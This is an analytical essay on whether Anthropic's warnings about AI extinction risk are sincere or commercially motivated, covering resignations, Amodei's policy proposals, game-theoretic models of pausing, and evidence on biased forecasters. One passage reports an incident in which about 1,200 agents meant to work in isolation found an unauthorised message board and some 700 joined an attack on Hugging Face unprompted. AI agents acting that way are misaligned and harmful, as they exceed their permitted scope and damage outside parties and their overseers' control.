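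Two senior colleagues who stayed then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. That admission is terrible publicity for a company whose brand is responsibility. Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low, and that the worry is what recursive self-improvement might produce.

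Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes a further remark, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If management had invented the fear for outsiders, one would expect senior employees to believe it least. But senior employees usually own more shares as well as knowing more, so the pattern would also appear if owning shares made people think AI was more powerful.

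These three are better sources on what AI researchers believe than on why Anthropic's management publishes what it does. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, where he trained models rather than writing press releases. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. In the same article, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, says some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' expected share sales.

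### The New Republic replies

The New Republic returned to the subject that week in *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*, a newsletter column by its deputy editor, Jason Linkins. Linkins found it hard to trust the motives of anyone in the industry, so he gave Coxon the benefit of the doubt "if only for a few paragraphs". He called it "a curious time" to resign and talk up the technology's destructive power, with Anthropic planning to go public in the autumn. He allowed that Coxon's words might be a genuine cry for help, but cited Meyboom's article as a reason to suspect they were one more attempt to excite investors.

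The timing is a much stronger argument against a chief executive with shares to sell than against Coxon, who gave up his shares just before they would have become valuable. The column does not mention this, though Axios had reported it the day after he resigned. Meyboom's article does not strengthen the case against Coxon either, since it is about companies raising money and he wasn't raising any.

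In the rest of the column, Linkins assumes that Coxon may be right, compares AI to nuclear weapons, and wants comprehensive rules about who controls it. Meyboom's article also combined doubts about the messengers with serious concern about the danger. Someone who cares about safety can reasonably hold both views, but then Coxon's sincerity matters much less to the argument than Linkins's sarcasm suggests.

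### Would a plot be foolish?

Alexander's remark that a plot would be "incredibly dumb" is most convincing as an argument against deliberate deception. Hundreds of people would have to keep the secret, many of them rich enough to leave, and anyone who exposed it would quickly become famous. The well-known people who have left in protest complain that the companies aren't acting on the danger, and none of them says the companies invented it.

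In September the research group Palisade released interviews about the risk of extinction with AI lab employees, most of whom had already left. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the labs, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that companies trying to spread fear would not silence the employees who feel it most. This is evidence against the idea that any frightening statement is good for business, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that a company wants to choose which frightening statements people hear, because such a company would also prefer its researchers to keep quiet.

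The heads of other technology companies haven't tried to sell AI through fear either. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has profited enormously from AI, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. If fear reliably sold AI, more executives would probably try it.

Most critics can make their argument without alleging a conspiracy. An executive may believe a warning, notice that it impresses investors and repeat it a little more often, perhaps without realizing it.

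### Honest people with a stake

People who expect AI to change the world are the most likely to start AI companies or work for them, so that belief can be more common inside the labs than outside without anyone lying or being persuaded of anything. In a group of 100 researchers, for example, 20 might expect AI to be either wonderful or catastrophic on a vast scale. If half of those 20 join frontier labs, but only a tenth of the other 80 do, the labs will employ 18 people, and 10 of them, or 56%, will hold that view. Among the researchers who stayed away, the share will be 12%.

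This could explain the gap that Field and colleagues found between lab researchers and academics, though the lab researchers may also have seen evidence the academics hadn't. It also weakens Alexander's argument from early statements. Amodei's worry in 2013 shows that he is sincere, but he runs a frontier lab partly because of that worry. Most of the thousands of scientists who thought in 2013 that AI was nothing special went into other work, and nobody asks them for forecasts.

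Money can bias an honest person's judgement. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people examine unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones, usually without noticing. Anthropic's founders have a lot of money at stake. At the offering price, every 1% of the company was worth about $15 billion.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A founder who owned 1% of the company and kept that pledge would be left with about $3 billion. If a forecast raised the share price by 10%, the founder would keep another $300 million and give another $1.2 billion to causes they chose and presumably care about. The pledge is good evidence against simple greed, but the founders still have a reason to want a high share price.

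The same applies to the staff. Before the share sale, Leicht predicted in *The Flood* that many people who care deeply about AI safety would soon become "very, very rich" and might spend their money on politics. An employee who hopes to use Anthropic shares to fund campaigns for AI safety laws has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

Owning shares should bias different beliefs in different directions. A shareholder would like to believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, that Anthropic will be ahead, and that careful people can manage the danger. The same person would rather not believe that the product may kill everyone and that the company has no plan to prevent it. If anything, motivated reasoning should have lowered Hubinger's estimate of the danger. It is more likely to have influenced Clark's forecast that AI will soon be able to build its own successor, because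 a shareholder would want that to be true.

Even unbiased beliefs can serve a commercial purpose, because a company chooses which of them to publicise and when. Suppose its leaders sincerely believe ten things about AI, and five of them make the company look important. If the company published only those five in the month before a share sale, it could mislead people without saying anything its leaders thought untrue.

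Several critics argue that AI-risk warnings serve companies' commercial interests without claiming that the warnings are insincere. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. The article cites Mozilla's estimate that such models were just over four months behind the leading American ones. A company in that position has a good reason to emphasize the dangers of open-weight models, even if it would have worried about them anyway. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is much more hostile, but it also grants that most people who warn of catastrophe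 are sincere. It accuses Anthropic of offering a "commercially useful version" of their beliefs.

Clark's lecture in Bangkok is a small example of such a choice. He told an audience full of bankers that AI would bring "great wealth and potentially great peril", then said he would concentrate on the benefits, and promised in his newsletter to discuss the risks in later issues. The lecture came nine days before Anthropic's prospectus became public. He may have thought economists most needed to hear about the benefits, and he did mention the peril openly. But a critic could believe everything he said and still fairly call the lecture a sales pitch.

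A clearer case came on 5 November, two weeks before the shares were listed, when METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That reason is believable, and it is also a safety reason if faster competitors would be more dangerous. But investors still learned how fast Anthropic was moving, and outsiders could not check the estimate.

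### Two reasons for one warning

The old statements, the surveys and the resignations are all evidence about motive. Amodei was already discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, which makes it less likely that he took up the subject to raise money in 2026. He could still be motivated both by concern about the dangers and by wanting to raise money. Meyboom's article allows for that, while Alexander is arguing against a cruder charge.

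The claim that the warnings benefit the people who issue them doesn't depend on whether Amodei or Clark believes them. If an investor reads Clark's forecast and decides to pay more for Anthropic's shares, Clark gets richer whether he wrote it out of fear or for profit. Alexander overlooks this when he calls all the stories about the companies false. Whether talk of extinction makes a program look clever, or pushes coverage of water use out of the newspapers, depends on how customers and editors react, so Amodei's statements from 2013 can't settle it.

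Better evidence about motive would have to come from Anthropic's internal records of how it decides what to publish and when. A shareholder lawsuit might make some of them public. For example, a message asking Amodei to finish his essay before the February funding round closed would support Meyboom's argument far better than the seventeen-day gap does.

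## Do Anthropic's proposals and conduct fit its warnings?

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's warnings with what it asks governments to do and what it does itself, even though they cannot read its internal messages. Meyboom makes this comparison briefly, arguing that Amodei's remedies are too modest for someone who thinks AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. Amodei proposed all five measures that The New Republic lists, from transparency laws to progressive taxation, but the list omits the measure he ranked highest.

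### What Amodei asked for in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that nobody should sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He called this "perhaps the most important single action we can take" and compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* mentions the chips even though it is a very short summary.

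Export controls are hard to call modest. Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers, and it had announced an investment in Anthropic two months before the essay appeared. The controls would also hold back the Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic, so the proposal is partly in Anthropic's interest.

The essay's other proposals also go well beyond Meyboom's list:

| Danger | What Amodei proposed in January 2026 |
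|---|---|
| AI systems with hostile goals | Better training, research into how models work, monitoring, public reports of problems, transparency laws |
| Mass destruction | Filters against help with biological weapons, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes, faster vaccines and other defences |
| Seizure of power | Chip export controls, AI for the armies and intelligence services of democracies, new legal limits on surveillance, an international taboo on the worst uses |
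| Economic disruption | Better data on jobs, reassigning staff instead of dismissing them, philanthropy, progressive taxation |

Some of these proposals are far-reaching. Amodei was open to a constitutional amendment against abuses of AI by the American government, and suggested that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should sometimes count as a crime against humanity. But Meyboom has a point about the first row. The only legislation Amodei wanted immediately to guard against AI systems escaping human control was a transparency law, which makes companies publish their safety procedures but leaves them free to release what they like.

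He defended this restraint by arguing that a company's voluntary precautions burden only the company, while a law also burdens people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. He added that rules written too early can force companies to run pointless tests, causing a backlash that makes better rules harder to pass. He wanted limited rules first and stronger ones if stronger evidence appeared, and he thought there was a decent chance that it would.

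That is a sensible position for someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is, but it fits badly with his timeline. He thought AI might be building its own successors within one to two years. If convincing evidence arrives a year before the danger and Congress needs two years to pass a law, the law comes a year too late. By June, Amodei saw the problem himself. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and said of transparency laws, export controls and data collection: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." In January he had presented limited rules as the most constructive thing to ask for, but now he described them as the most that politics would allow. This concedes a good part of Meyboom's criticism, but it also explains why his proposals were modest, since someone who expects Congress to reject a strong bill may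 honestly ask for a weak one.

Amodei also explains in the January essay why he did not propose a halt. He thought the method for building powerful AI was so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. He also thought that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a way to make them stop. He hoped for a slight slowdown at most, in which democracies would deny China chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

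Meyboom says almost the same thing in the article's next paragraph, writing that the system "cannot allow" anyone to stop. If that is true, we can infer very little about what Amodei believes from his failure to demand a halt.

### From transparency laws to a speed limit

Amodei's demands grew soon after Meyboom's article. In June he called for America to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. He said he now had the evidence he had been waiting for, above all Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into computer systems.

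In *When AI builds itself*, published the same month, Anthropic thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It proposed a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing a slowdown, so that a lab that stopped could check that its rivals had stopped too. Some coverage left out the word "option"; Nolan (2026), for example, reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* called Anthropic's proposal a "throwaway response to a looming apocalypse".

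In July, an accident at OpenAI gave Amodei a reason to go further. According to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised message board. Without being asked, some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and one ran code on an outside company's systems.

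In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the whole industry, both because of the attack and because AI was speeding up AI research. His plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

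In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", so this was a change of mind. He explained part of it by writing that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because studying the models of that time to prevent later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the geopolitical obstacle he had described in January was still there.

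In October Anthropic promoted a federal bill with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, the same numbers California uses to define a catastrophic risk. A law with those thresholds would apply to disasters far smaller than the ones Amodei describes in his essays.

Amodei (2026) added detail to the plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would also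 set capability levels that no company could exceed without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not suggest what those levels should be. In *ModelTalk*, on the ChinaTalk podcast, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure where the frontier is, which would make such levels hard to set.

This programme goes well beyond transparency and taxes. It developed much as Amodei had said in January that it would, with stronger rules following stronger evidence. But the public had also become far more worried about AI by November, which made it easier to ask for strict laws.

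Critics who expect a catastrophe still find the programme too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no reason for that belief and does not explain how he would find out if it was wrong. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want a pause if everyone, including China, took part. The answer would help show how far Amodei opposes a pause because he doubts it is possible, and how far because he wants to keep building.

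### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its proposals, which place little burden on the company until somebody enacts them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the extra safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Earlier versions also committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026, about a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic dropped that commitment, reasoning that stopping alone would help nobody while less careful competitors carried on. Meyboom does not mention the change, although it supports the article's picture of a race that nobody can leave far better than the list of remedies does.

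The evaluators have also had less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but wrote in December that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect. He also recalls that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

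Anthropic's announcements of 30 November are more consistent with its warnings. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, and said no particular incident had caused the delay. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it was better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and the company reported fixing over 18,000 internal security problems.

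Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, did not slow down with him.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait four to six times as long, a gap that Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. One would expect this gap from a company that fears losing ground to rivals, but also from one that wants credit for caution while giving up little. Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier promise.

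Some precautions also help Anthropic's business. Kahn (2026) made this point in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* the day after the January essay appeared, more than three months before Meyboom. He wrote that work meant to prevent catastrophes had also made Anthropic's models more reliable and controllable, which business customers value, and that the essay therefore also served as marketing without being insincere. Training a model to follow written principles fits his description well, but the filters that block help with biological weapons fit it less well, because few customers would pay extra for them. Amodei put the filters' cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

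### Too weak to be sincere, too strong to be disinterested

David Sacks had made the opposite criticism to Meyboom's, accusing Anthropic of asking for too much. In October 2025 Clark published an essay describing AI as a real and mysterious creature that people were right to fear. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that were hurting start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies.

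Sacks renewed his criticism after the September essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they should slow down if they were frightened and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said that failing to do so would reveal "another bid for regulatory capture".

One critic thus finds Anthropic's proposals too weak to be sincere, while another thinks they are strict enough to serve the company's own interests. Both could be correct, because a rule might be too weak to prevent a catastrophe and still expensive enough to ruin a small competitor. Whether the second criticism is right depends on who would bear the costs.

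SB 53 mostly burdens Anthropic and companies of its size. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that train models with enormous computing power and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law covered Anthropic, whose run-rate revenue was about $7 billion when Sacks made his accusation, but affected almost no start-ups. Anthropic did gain a little, because the law required its rivals to do things Anthropic was already doing. But such light requirements are a poor way to keep out competitors, and they also give Meyboom reason to doubt that the law would avert a disaster.

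The later proposals could do more to protect large companies. Suppose compulsory tests, audits and evaluators cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but less than 0.1% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue reached $81 billion in November. Amodei would exempt companies that are not at the frontier, but a newcomer with a powerful model and few customers would still have to spend the largest share of its revenue on compliance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such burdens would strangle new companies and suggests that the rules could also hurt open-source models.

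The same article criticises the choice of evaluators. METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Companies routinely pay their own auditors, so the contract does not prove anything improper, but it gives Accenture a reason to be lenient. A law could reduce the problem by letting a public agency choose the evaluators and making the labs pay for them.

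The charge of self-interest is most convincing when applied to an agreement among the labs to slow down together. Il Foglio remarks that competitors who jointly limit how fast their products improve are usually called a "cartel". The labs could all spend less on training, and the leader would stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern was genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a "ruse".

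Il Foglio sensibly distinguishes between the steps of Amodei's plan. Letting outside evaluators into the company requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy, so that promise is credible, while the other two steps also restrain its competitors. But any effective plan to slow a race among several companies has to restrain competitors too, so those two steps are not evidence of bad faith just because they do.

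### When can a racer afford to stop?

Sacks thinks the labs can simply slow down, but Meyboom thinks they can't. A simple game shows how either outcome is possible. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
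| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meyboom's description of the AI race closely fits the prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better to race in either case, and so does B, so each ends up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

Suppose a company that races alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a model built in a hurry or because the company may have to pay for damage from an accident it causes. If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. A joint pause is now stable, because neither company gains by breaking it. But a joint race is stable too, since a company that pauses alone still gets 0. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better if *p* is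 above one half.

In this second game the companies mostly need reassurance, which evaluators inside each lab could provide. A law could do more, even in the original game. If the government takes 2 points from any company that races, racing alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth −1. Each company then does better to pause whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. This is the best reply to Sacks's advice that the labs should go ahead without Washington.

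The response to Amodei's September essay at first looked like the second game. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman had also reportedly expressed a worry that a company in the second game would have. The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that he had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

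But a company in the first game would also praise a joint pause, because a payoff of 3 is better than 1, and then race anyway. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Google kept releasing models. Only OpenAI's promise about evaluators was something rivals could check.

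Anthropic's six-week delay fits neither table, because pausing alone is the worst choice whenever the other company races. The obvious explanation is that a company with a lead can survive a short pause. Real companies can also slow down by weeks or months and watch their rivals, instead of making a single choice between stopping and racing as in the game. The second game seems to describe the American labs better than Meyboom's does, at least for small slowdowns that outsiders can verify.

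The first game is more plausible between America and China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the newspaper's view, Amodei assumes this outcome when he asks America to slow down and tighten its export controls at the same time. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, Amodei should put more effort into sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing, an idea the newspaper says he gave a single sentence.

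Checking an agreement with China would be much harder than checking one at home. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but the newspaper observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be good, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also expresses more hope for domestic rules than for international ones.

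### Staff, shareholders, lawsuits and China

Meyboom's four obstacles to stopping are not equally serious for Anthropic.

The claim about employees is partly right, since some engineers would leave a lab that stopped building, but others leave because their lab will not slow down, as Coxon did in September. AI Futures Project quotes a July letter in which lab employees asked for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. A moderate slowdown might therefore attract some of the people a lab most wants, though a complete halt would leave most of its researchers with little to do.

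A modest slowdown has not ruined Anthropic's valuation. Its shares rose on the day it announced the training delay, though other good news helped. Investors would surely react differently to an indefinite halt, because the share price depends on years of further growth.

Shareholder lawsuits are a weaker obstacle for Anthropic than for an ordinary company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its business affects. It is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can challenge that balance in court only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Any large fund could easily meet that condition, but winning would be difficult because the law protects directors who make an informed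 decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

Shareholders also cannot simply replace the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors. The trust and the company's legal form would make it harder for investors to punish a board that slowed down, but neither forces the board to slow down. Meyboom doesn't mention the trust or the legal form, and writes as if all the companies had the same legal duties.

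China remains the most serious obstacle, though Washington also resisted at first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Chinese observers already had doubts about Anthropic. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had pointed out that the company called for a slowdown soon after filing to go public.

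The two governments did not keep entirely to those positions. By the end of September the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and had recommended that the American industry take steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. The hotline falls far short of a joint pause, but either country could use it to share evidence of an accident with the other. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, American labs could spend a few extra weeks on each model without losing their lead, but they would lose it if they stopped for two years and China did not.

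### The Manhattan Project

Meyboom's comparison with the Manhattan Project makes AI look more exceptional than it is. The bomb's builders did work under government control and against a defined enemy, and none of them held shares in the result, but their end point was less definite than Meyboom suggests. They began because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany was not going to, but he was unusual. The others carried on, and after Germany surrendered, America used the bombs on Japan. The project formally closed after the war, but weapons work continued and produced the hydrogen bomb in 1952.

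Some of the people who have built AI have publicly expressed remorse. Hinton left Google to warn about the technology he had helped to create, and Clark has spoken of his own culpability, though he still works at Anthropic. The AI researchers who signed the July letter asked for limits while they could still affect what their companies built, whereas many atomic scientists campaigned for arms control only after the bomb existed.

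## How far should a forecast be discounted when its author profits from it?

Evidence about Anthropic's motives cannot settle whether Clark's forecast is true. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source, but benzene does have a ring, and chemists accepted the idea because it explained their experiments. The source would have mattered a great deal if they had had only Kekulé's word for it.

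A forecaster's financial interest affects how much a listener learns from the forecast, but not what AI will be able to do in 2028.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks a forecast has a 30% chance of being true, and then hears a disinterested expert make it. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, 300 would be true and 700 false. If the expert makes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, the listener hears 270 true forecasts and 140 false ones. The listener should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to about 66%, the share of those 410 forecasts that are true.

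If 300 of 1,000 possible forecasts are true, an expert who profits from them might make 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. The listener would then hear 270 true forecasts and 420 false ones, so about 39% of what they hear would be true. If the expert would make every forecast whether or not it was true, that share would be 30%, the same as among all possible forecasts.

| Speaker | Makes the forecast if true | Makes it if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 30% to |
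|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| Interested expert | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Expert who says it regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |

The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third. It measures how much more likely the forecast is to be made if it is true than if it is false. The listener multiplies their prior odds that the forecast is true by this ratio. With a ratio of 4.5, prior odds of 30 to 70 become 135 to 70, a probability of 66%.

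The credibility claim, that the warnings deserve less belief because the companies profit from them, is right if it means that Clark's forecast should move people less than the same forecast from someone with nothing to gain. It is wrong if it means that people should think the forecast less likely to come true than they did before he made it, because his profiting from the forecast makes it weaker evidence but isn't evidence against it. Even in the last row, the listener ends up where they started.

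Hearing a forecast should make a listener less confident in it only if the speaker was more likely to make it when it was false. That could happen if AI companies close to recursive self-improvement kept quiet to protect their lead, while companies far from it talked about it to raise money. If a company would make the forecast 60% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, hearing it should lower a listener's confidence from 30% to about 22%. Anthropic's critics have not argued this, and it would be hard to reconcile with what outside evaluators found at the company in the autumn.

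Bias also does less damage when readers know its size, because they can correct for it. If they knew that Clark added 20 percentage points to every estimate, they could treat his 60% as 40%. But nobody knows how much his position affects his estimates, or whether it affects them at all.

Hearing the same forecast from several people with the same interest adds little evidence. Five independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a listener's probability from 30% to about 76%. Five executives who all speak because their companies are about to sell shares provide closer to one expert's worth of evidence.

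### Analysts and drug trials

The 60% in the second row of the table is invented, but other fields have measured how financial interest affects expert opinion. Stock analysts are the easiest to study because they make thousands of recommendations, and researchers can soon check each one against share prices.

An investment bank earns fees by helping a company sell shares to the public, and its analysts may then advise investors on whether to buy them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack examined American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after the banks were first allowed to comment, analysts at the lead bank issued 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended then did worse than those recommended by analysts whose firms had not handled the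 sale.

*Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (2007), by Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman, covers recommendations from 1996 to mid-2003. Buy recommendations from the independent firms earned about 8 percentage points a year more than those from the banks. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations did better than the independent firms', by roughly 4.5 points a year. A bank that tells investors to sell risks annoying a client, so its analysts presumably need a good reason to do it.

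A financial interest also seems to distort some kinds of statement more than others. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found in 1998 that analysts at banks that had sold a company's shares gave it more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than other analysts did, but their forecasts of its earnings were not generally higher. Exaggerating a five-year growth forecast is much safer for an analyst than exaggerating an earnings forecast, which the company's published results can show to be wrong within months.

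Like these analysts, Clark gains from a high share price, and he has more at stake than they did because he helped found the company. His forecast is also long-term, though it has a date. But a buy recommendation contains only good news, while Clark also wrote in his essay that the systems might escape control. Researchers could measure the analysts' bias only because they had so many recommendations to compare. Clark has made few such forecasts, and the dates for the important ones have not passed.

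Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane Library review by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, examined 75 studies of industry sponsorship. Trials sponsored by industry were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Ordinary flaws in method did not explain the difference, since industry trials were about as rigorous as the others and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment.

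Part of the explanation is that companies choose what to publish. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues searched medical journals for 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had seen all the results. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three appeared with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

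A positive trial had a 97% chance of appearing in a journal as positive (37 of 38), and a disappointing one had a 31% chance (11 of 36), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. A reader who initially thought a trial had a 30% chance of being positive should have raised that to about 58% on seeing a positive article. The discount is substantial, since an honest record of the same trials would have shown the reader almost exactly what the FDA thought, but the articles were still informative.

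Like drug companies, AI companies run many of the tests of their own products and decide which results to release. The comparison is weaker for forecasts, because a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, while a forecast for 2028 rests on a judgement that no experiment can check in advance.

### What Clark said and what he cited

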